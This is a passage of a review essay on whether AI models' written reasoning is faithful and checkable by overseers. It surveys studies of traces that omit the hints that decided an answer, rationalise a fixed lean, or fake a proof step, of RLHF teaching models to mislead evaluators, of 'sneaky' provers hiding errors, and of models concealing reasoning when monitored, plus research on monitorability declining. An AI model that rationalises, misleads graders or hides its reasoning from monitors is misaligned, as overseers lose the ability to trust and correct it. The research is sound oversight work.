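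Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When the researchers swapped the names, the correct answer became yes. The model again answered no, but now it argued that the places were on different continents, so neither was south of the other in any meaningful sense. It said no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. Each argument looks reasonable alone, so a reader would have to see both to notice that the model had changed its standard for what counts as south.

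A model can contradict itself by accident, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that whole group of questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5%. The correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean. The river pair meets the first condition, with 99% accuracy on one question and 37% on the other.

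Of 4,834 question pairs, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49%, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.04% (two pairs), when it could write a short reasoning trace first. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining data is ambiguous. That is higher than the best models' unfaithfulness rates, so the few pairs counted against those models may reflect ambiguous questions rather than unfaithful reasoning.

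The cause is still uncertain for the models with higher rates. Faulty recall might explain some of the unfaithful pairs, because rewording a question could lead a model to recall different facts, such as a different release date for the same film. It can't explain the pairs that had the same facts in both directions but a different argument. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% were of this kind. The researchers also found signs of the yes-or-no lean in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

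More reasoning didn't always improve faithfulness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly less faithful when its reasoning allowance rose from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. With the smaller allowance, it had often declined to answer for lack of information, but with the larger one it sometimes went on to invent a reason for answering yes or no.

The same study covered difficult mathematics, where a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. One problem, from the Putnam competition, is to find the whole numbers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that n = 1 works, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step obviously invalid. Arcuschin and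 colleagues found such shortcuts in all six models they tested, though less often in the reasoning models.

They conclude that traces are more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying correct ones. For example, a reader who spots the missing proof in the Putnam trace has good reason to withhold trust, but a reader who finds no gap has learned only that the written argument is coherent.

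### Sound reasoning that leaves out the decisive evidence

A careful reader could catch the gap in the Putnam trace. In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie looked for traces with no such gap. They asked six small models questions in arithmetic, school science and general knowledge, then asked again with the correct answer presented as a user's guess. For each model, they took 30 cases in which the answer changed from wrong to right.

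The traces did not acknowledge the guess in 173 of these 180 cases. One of the researchers judged that the reasoning in 87 of the 173, about half, would justify the answer if taken at face value (36.7% to 58.6% for individual models). Checking the logic of those 87 traces would not have revealed that the models had failed the same question moments earlier and succeeded only because the answer was in the prompt.

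Richards and colleagues describe these traces as disconnected from what produced the answer, which may go too far. A hint could have steered a model towards a valid derivation that it then used to reach the answer, much as a student who has seen the answer at the back of the book may find the right method more easily. The experiment can't distinguish this from a derivation that played no part in producing the answer. In both cases, an overseer would overestimate how well the model would do without the hint.

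For an agent, the equivalent might be a coding task where an old file contains the solution. The agent's explanation of the bug could be sound but not show that the agent would have failed without that file.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

All of these experiments infer what happened inside the model from its behaviour. Other experiments look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something, such as the model's eventual answer, from those numbers.

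*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a particularly simple probe for yes-or-no questions. It takes the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, and averages them separately for questions that the model goes on to answer with yes and with no. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

w = average(yes) − average(no)

For a new question with activations x, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w. It is higher the more closely x points in the "yes" direction. The AUROC of these scores measures how well they predict the answer. If it is well above 0.5, the activations contained information about the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

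*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict a model's final answer at different points in its reasoning trace: using a probe to read the model's activations, cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once, and having a separate AI model read the text so far. The study used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

On MMLU-Redux, a broad knowledge test that mostly requires recall, the probe could predict the answer long before the reader of the text could. In 215 of 522 of DeepSeek-R1's traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% at every step. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

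They found much less of this on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their score compares how quickly the probe and the text reader improved as the trace went on, and a score near zero means the two improved at about the same pace. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier test and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder questions its text revealed the answer about as fast as its activations did. GPT-OSS showed a smaller drop, from 0.435 to 0.227.

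Changes of mind in the text were also partly informative. In a question about Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that was right for an older version of the language. At step 38 DeepSeek-R1 noted the difference between versions, and the answer in the text and the probe's prediction both changed. In traces where the probe was confident throughout, the model reconsidered or backtracked about half as often per step as in other traces, so a "wait, actually" is not always a sign of genuine doubt.

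An answer that an agent settles on before writing out its reasoning can still be a good one. People often know an answer and then write a good argument for it. But an overseer can't assume that the agent was still looking for an answer as it wrote the argument and could have reached a different one.

This matters more when the decision is an action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. The probes sometimes succeeded before the model had produced any reasoning. The researchers then altered the model's activations to push it towards the opposite decision. This reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often rationalised the new decision instead of resisting it. A refund agent with this tendency could write an equally orderly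 case for paying a refund or refusing it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, compared the actions agents took after reasoning with those they took when forced to act immediately. The agents did household tasks, ran science experiments and used tools in simulated environments. Both types of action improved in parallel during training, and reasoning kept its advantage but didn't increase it. When the researchers replaced an agent's reasoning with a trace that supported a different action, agents later in training were more likely to keep to the action they would have taken without reasoning.

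That is less worrying for an overseer than it may sound, because a trajectory records the instructions, run history and latest tool results that were in the agent's prompt. The evidence that determined the action may therefore be in the trajectory even when the stated reason isn't the real one.

### When the writing does real work

Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from these results. In Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University calls reasoning traces "mumblings" that may help a model recall information without describing any reasoning. His laboratory replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. In a 2024 New York University study, strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the company's model reasons as a human would and dismisses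 some of the critical research as based on obsolete models. All the researchers in the Quanta article accepted that failures of small, open models may not carry over to the latest ones.

But the dots show only that a model can sometimes do without meaningful text. A model may still need to write down intermediate results when a task takes more steps than it can complete internally, and an overseer can then read them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued this in August 2025 and found that traces were highly informative when tasks were too hard to do without writing. This would also explain why Boppana and colleagues found so little performative reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 on the science questions. Many hint experiments, by contrast, use hints that require no working, such as a professor's suggestion, which a model can follow in one step.

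An incomplete reasoning trace can still be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* tested how well an AI monitor could identify properties of a model's behaviour. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs, and models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) also called such monitoring promising but imperfect, and warned that it may be fragile.

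The disagreement is partly about what a trace is for. A trace can be valuable for detecting an intention to misbehave even if it misses half the cases, but that miss rate would make a clean trace weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail even when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about influence, or why a model gave an answer, from questions about process, or what steps it took. Suppose a refund agent has to work out a partial refund on a mixed order with two discounts. It may need to write out the arithmetic, so the trace would accurately record the process. But the trace could omit that the agent decided to offer a refund because the customer threatened a bad review.

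### Reasoning that models no longer write down

The case for necessity also depends on what models can't yet do without writing, and that is changing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this by having models solve mathematics problems without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to an estimated 6 minutes.

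*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result with a broader set of tasks. It estimates that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra gets nearly everything right on many of the tests. Leaving out those tests gives 9.2 minutes, which the researchers think is probably too low.

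A refund decision takes a person a few minutes at most, so a model of this kind might make the whole decision internally, without needing to write the paragraph about the 30-day rule. For a long software project, the agent would still need to write down much of its working.

General progress seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover gathers evidence for the link with text prediction and asks all the leading developers to publish their figures.

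The OpenAI study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their traces contain when told to. The company's earlier work had found that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did no meaningful harm to monitorability. The two results are compatible, since a model that can leave something out on request may not do so otherwise. The newer study calls its measures imperfect proxies but still concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

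AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. Older disclosure rates may therefore be a poor guide to current models, even where the experiments were sound.

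### Separate tests for faithfulness and correctness

A hint experiment can prove that a trace left out something that affected the answer, but not that a trace is complete, because researchers detect only the influences they planted. It also can't establish how common omissions are in ordinary work, where nobody has a second run with the influence removed for comparison. Richards and colleagues say that there is no reliable method for estimating how common they are.

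The design also reveals very little about correctness, because the researcher decides in advance whether the hint is right. Richards and colleagues always hinted at the correct answer and kept only the cases where the model reached it, so every answer in their sample was correct, while 96% of the traces were unfaithful. If they had hinted at wrong answers instead, every model that followed the hint would have been wrong, and the traces might have been just as silent. All four combinations are possible:

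| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful trace | The model follows a professor's suggestion and says so, and the professor is right | The model follows a professor's suggestion and says so, and the professor is wrong |
| Unfaithful trace | The model gets the answer from a user's guess but presents a valid derivation | The model leans towards "no" but presents an argument about continents |

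To find out how strongly faithfulness is linked to correctness, researchers would have to test both on the same tasks, using an intervention to test faithfulness and an answer key or the environment state to test correctness. Answers with faithful reasoning could even be less likely to be correct. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An overseer who rejected every answer whose reasoning didn't disclose the hint would mostly have rejected answers that the hint had helped.

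## Training experiments: how wrong work becomes more convincing

A model's training partly determines how often its wrong answers are coherent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, an answer key or a reward model (a program that predicts people's ratings). A grader that can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one will give both the same score, so training can make answers more convincing faster than it makes them more correct.

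### One training update

Suppose the shop's refund limit is 10 days after delivery, so an agent should refuse a refund for a kettle that arrived 12 days ago. A model in training produces only two responses, equally often, and both approve the refund. In the muddled response, it writes that 12 is more than 10 but approves anyway. In the orderly response, it misstates the limit as 30 days, notes that 12 is less than 30, and approves. A grader who doesn't look up the policy gives the orderly response a reward of 1 and the muddled one a reward of 0.

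In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each response has a weight, and a higher weight makes the response more likely. One update changes the weight as follows:

change in weight = step size × probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

The average reward here is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the orderly response gains 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25, and the muddled one loses 0.25. The weights now differ by 0.5, so the orderly response has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. A second update raises it to 73%. The grader now approves 73% of the model's work instead of 50%, but all of it is still wrong.

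A real model would sometimes refuse the refund correctly, and a grader who accepted that response too would make both the refusal and the approval more likely. A small difference in reward may then determine which one the model ends up favouring. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that a small change in rewards has only a limited effect on the value of each response but can still change which response is best. If a correct refusal scores 0.80 and a persuasive approval 0.79, a grader's bias of 0.02 towards confident wording would put the wrong response first. The theorem is about the best possible behaviour under a given reward, which training may not reach.

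### Persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the most popular way to refine a language model after its initial training. One of their models read long passages, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve algorithm problems. Both models had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even for 2024.

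Having people grade the training attempts would have cost too much, so the researchers automated the rewards. For the reading task, they tried a specialised reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one based on people's preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, an attempt earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. A pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

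Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

| Before → after training | Reading, specialised reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
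|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Highest possible likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 2.4 → 1.5 | 2.1 → 1.4 | 3.4 → 2.1 |

The last row assumes that evaluators accepted every correct output, so the real ratios were probably lower. With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance after training. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs produced after training.

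Training made the reading model's arguments more coherent, among other changes. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. Afterwards, it argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

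Wrong programs instead became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, but they passed the evaluators' tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. Training had favoured whatever got past the evaluator, which made arguments more coherent and code less clear.

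When the researchers instead rewarded models for true correctness, correctness improved and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could not check whether an argument was true. The software also cut the passages given to the model in training from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

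The replication team gave the full passages to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, which it had done in their rerun of the original setup. Access to the full passages therefore explains the large gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the new prompts may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

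According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators also work without full information. But the original paper didn't mention this and presented the training as standard practice.

The original result is still relevant to agents, because a reward model without access to the passage is in much the same position as an overseer who reads a trajectory but never opens the database. The experiment is a reasonable warning about training on that overseer's verdicts, but its numbers are a poor guide to what happens when graders can check the facts.

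Chandna and colleagues' replication reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so it's unclear whether better training made the 28% of answers that were still wrong easier or harder to spot. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### Rewarding only the final answer

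Samineni and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps. The reward depended only on whether the final answer matched an answer key, so a wrong answer received no credit, however persuasive the solution. But every token in a solution received equal credit, including those in bad steps.

GPT-4o then looked for four types of error in the solutions:

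- **False premise:** the solution misreads the problem or assumes something that isn't in it.
- **False rule:** it uses the wrong operation or leaves out a necessary step.
- **Calculator error:** it gets the arithmetic wrong.
- **Format error:** it doesn't present the final answer in the required form.

A solution with none of these errors counted as coherent. On problems that only the trained model got right, its coherence was about 85%, compared with 0% for the original model. On problems that both models got right, the trained model's coherence was as high as 96%, also higher than the original model's.

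The original model's 0% is less striking than it looks, because the researchers scored coherence only when the final answer was correct. The model was bound to score zero on problems it had got wrong, however orderly its solutions were. When the researchers sampled several solutions to a problem, they also counted the problem as coherent if at least one solution with a correct final answer had no errors.

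GPT-4o's labels weren't very reliable either. They were right 57.8% of the time on a test set with 100 error-free solutions and 25 examples of each error type. If the set covered the four types above, labelling every solution error-free would have scored 50%.

Even with perfect labels, the study would give only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, because it didn't measure how often wrong solutions were coherent. A model that learns to write tidier steps will probably write them on problems it gets wrong too, so training could make its wrong solutions more coherent.

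Grading against an answer key also gives full credit for a correct answer with a bad argument. Xu points out that a model can find the answer by a shortcut and then make up a plausible justification, since the reward doesn't discourage this. Some developers instead use reward models that score individual steps.

### Learning to justify rewarded behaviour

Training can also reward behaviour that a model's later instructions forbid. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained on user feedback consistently justified the behaviour that had earned high rewards, even if they had to misread the situation to do so. The paper called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of building elaborate arguments for conclusions they already favour.

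In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, in five settings. One rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. Each of the other four rewarded a fixed preference, such as taking a smaller payment now over a larger one later. They then gave each trained model written principles that required the opposite of what it had been rewarded for.

As training went on, the models broke the principles more often and increasingly argued that they were following them. One model had instructions to choose the greatest long-term benefit but took the immediate payoff. Its reasoning about the larger payoff was "I may not even need it in a year".

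The researchers also asked the original Llama 3 8B to judge whether each answer followed the principles, both with and without the reasoning. In some cases the judge correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. These reversals became more common with training in all five settings.

A stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of 60 cases, however much the model had been trained. But Howe and Carroll note that companies often use small judges to save time and money. Referring doubtful cases to a stronger judge wouldn't help much if the small one approved the bad answers without flagging them as doubtful.

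Motivated reasoning can still be faithful, since a model may reach its decision through the distorted argument it writes down. A hint experiment therefore might not detect the distortion. Penalising bad reasoning directly may not help. Howe and Carroll cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which models learned to conceal their reasoning when training penalised its content.

The experiment exaggerates ordinary training in some ways. All the training data rewarded the unwanted behaviour, which a careful developer would avoid. The main prompt also had the model give its preferred answer before working through the principles, which encourages rationalisation. With a stricter prompt, models followed the principles more often, but in most settings they still did so less as training continued.

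### Training for solutions that a weaker model can check

If training can make wrong work more convincing, it might also make correct work easier to verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics. Each round of their training game had three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
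2. A larger model, the prover, learned two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and started the next round.

In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every incorrect solution. Acceptance by that verifier would prove a solution correct. Real models can only approximate this.

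For comparison, the researchers trained a prover on final answers alone. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. A solution can be free of listed errors and still be hard for a hurried person to follow, so this result need not contradict the rise in coherence that Samineni and colleagues found.

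Over successive rounds, the helpful prover got more answers right, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and much more often correct. It was still less accurate than a model trained on answers alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%.

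The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find. In the first round, one solution added 45 and 90 to get 110. In a later round, the problem was to split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet between two people, when a $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. The sneaky prover wrote that 1,150 ÷ 400 is 3.25, rounded up to four gallons, and charged each person $100. The correct result is 2.875, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each. Every step after the division follows correctly from the wrong result. People caught fewer sneaky solutions as the rounds went on, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

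In another version, the researchers rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, not for being right. The prover's accuracy could then fall below 20% against verifiers from early rounds. These verifiers saw the whole problem, so this result is better evidence for the basic mechanism than the disputed reading experiment. Verifiers became harder to exploit with more rounds of training, and larger ones improved faster.

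The size of the verifier also mattered in the main game. Training worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training, but was unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

Kim and Lee avoided most of the accuracy loss by dividing the work between two models. One solved the problem, and the other, a "translator", rewrote the solution so that a small verifier could check it. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. Their version of the original method reached only 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

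A translation may reveal little about how the solver reached its answer, so this approach gives up some faithfulness to make correctness easier to check. It also requires problems with known answers. Developers of an agent that handles refunds could check the database to see which runs succeeded. They would have more trouble with open-ended research, which may have no agreed answer to train on.

### Larger models and longer checks

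Most of these experiments used models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and even the GPT-4 models are now old. A more capable model could be better or worse for an overseer. It can find more correct answers, so it has less need to bluff, but its remaining mistakes may be subtler, like those the sneaky prover learned to make.

The human evaluators had between 45 seconds and ten minutes per item. With more time, they would probably have caught the bad division in the paint problem, but they might not have caught a well-hidden bug. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how results vary with evaluators' ability. Short checks may also be realistic for people reviewing an agent's work. In the research run that Pilditch and colleagues examined, the main agent made roughly 554 tool calls, which would take almost seven hours to review at 45 seconds each.

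These experiments also graded single answers or programs, whereas an agent's trajectory includes tool results that can contradict its account. Training might teach an agent to take those results more seriously, or to explain them away. To find out, researchers would have to save versions of an agent at several points in training, use the environment state to identify each version's failed runs, and count how many of those runs were coherent.

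## Experiments on people who read AI reasoning

Psychologists studied how consistent evidence affects people's confidence long before AI agents existed, and more recent experiments test people who read a model's reasoning.

### Confidence in evidence that repeats itself

Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) found that people become more confident when pieces of evidence agree with each other. For example, people predict a B average more confidently for a student with two Bs than for a student with an A and a C. In the standard statistical model of prediction, the two forecasts are equally accurate.

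In their experiment, volunteers predicted students' college grades from pairs of aptitude-test scores. The researchers told the volunteers that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that the scores in one pair were highly correlated and those in the other were not. For half the volunteers, the researchers swapped the test names between the pairs, so the names couldn't explain the result.

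The correlated pair is the worse guide, because the second score mostly repeats the first. If each test has a correlation of r with grades, and the two tests have a correlation of c with each other, the best linear prediction from both explains this share of the variation in grades:

R² = 2r² ÷ (1 + c)

Suppose r, each test's correlation with the outcome, is 0.4. Two uncorrelated tests then explain 32% of the variation in the outcome. Two tests that have a correlation of 0.8 with each other explain about 18%, barely more than the 16% that one test explains alone.

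The volunteers were still more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair, whatever grade they were predicting (t = 4.80, 129 degrees of freedom, p < .001). If each volunteer used both pairs, the effect is moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. An earlier version of the paper, Kahneman and Tversky (1972), mentions the same result in several studies but gives no figures.

Kahneman and Tversky called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity. They noted that it often persists even when people know about it. An interviewer can feel certain about a job candidate while knowing that interviews are unreliable.

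An overseer who reads an agent's reasoning and then a final report that repeats it may likewise feel twice as well informed. But overseers can check whether one step follows from another, which nobody can do with a pair of test scores. Experiments with actual AI reasoning can test whether that helps them.

### Do explanations help readers spot wrong answers?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) assigned 25 high school graduates to each of five conditions. Each person saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems themselves. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

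Every participant saw the question and the AI's answer, and the condition determined what else they saw. The last column of the table shows the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
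| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| A separate argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

Palod and colleagues describe reasoning traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept answers whether or not they are right. That fits the one-sided argument, since people who saw it accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. It fits the trace less well, since people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without it, but accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right ones with it. The answers they accepted were right 58% of the time with the trace and 53% without it, so it seems to have given them a little information.

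The study is too small to establish even that. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments. If those judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 14.6-point difference would run from about 2 to 28 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because each person made several judgments and many people judged the same problems. The paper doesn't test whether the difference between the trace and the answer alone is significant, because its significance tests only compare the other conditions with the two-sided one.

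Participants also said whether each trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The published percentages imply that they found the trace helpful for 62% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Feeling that they had followed the reasoning was therefore strongly associated with accepting an answer, but only weakly with the answer being right. Finding a trace helpful isn't quite the same as finding it coherent, however.

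How helpful readers found an explanation wasn't a good guide to its faithfulness. They found DeepSeek-R1's real reasoning trace helpful in 56.5% of cases and the one-sided argument helpful in 83%. A different model had written that argument after seeing the answer, so it couldn't describe how DeepSeek-R1 had worked.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with text that was easier to read. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

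| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave answers without any support, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. They also raised people's confidence in their final answers, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when Theta was right and 0.55 when it was wrong.

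The two experiments may differ on wrong answers because the researchers obtained the text in different ways. Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT which answer to defend, so their explanations resemble the one-sided arguments in the exam study. In both cases, people accepted about four percentage points more of the wrong answers than when they saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues did not test that difference. A raw trace comes from a model that is still working on the problem, so it may contain signs of difficulty that a finished argument leaves out. One participant in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people diagnose faulty reasoning, looked for errors where the model kept repeating itself, which an overseer could not do with only a polished report.

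A model's explanation can fail to convey the model's uncertainty about its answer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the study, people overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations.

Asking readers what they find useful may not solve the problem. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several ways of laying out a model's reasoning, using some traces with planted errors. The formats people preferred didn't help them verify the reasoning, and people were better at detecting and locating errors in simpler step-by-step traces. The preferred formats also risked leading people to see errors in correct traces, and to trust the reasoning highly with little willingness to check it.

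### Contradictions are easier to notice than missing steps

A reader who accepts a wrong answer may have missed an error in the reasoning, or the reasoning may not have contained one. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, separated these possibilities by planting errors. They used 400 everyday moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some of the reasoning unchanged and, in the rest, removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

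Each of 800 participants read one piece of reasoning. They said whether it contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average agreement (1–7) | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
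| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers reported no error in 84.5% of the clean reasoning and 31% of the reasoning with a contradiction. They were therefore 2.7 times as likely to report no error when the reasoning was clean as when it contained a contradiction. For reasoning with a missing step, the ratio is only 1.4, so a report of no error is weaker evidence that no step is missing than that there is no contradiction.

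Two annotators who checked the planted errors judged the reasoning still coherent overall in 97.5% of cases. An overseer who checked only for coherence would therefore have passed nearly all of it.

The low figure for missing steps may partly understate readers' ability because, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, some people may have thought a missing step too obvious to need stating. Researchers who grade coherence also disagree about whether such steps must be included. But when Park's team examined ordinary reasoning from six models, the most common type of error in every model was omission, which is also the type readers were worst at noticing.

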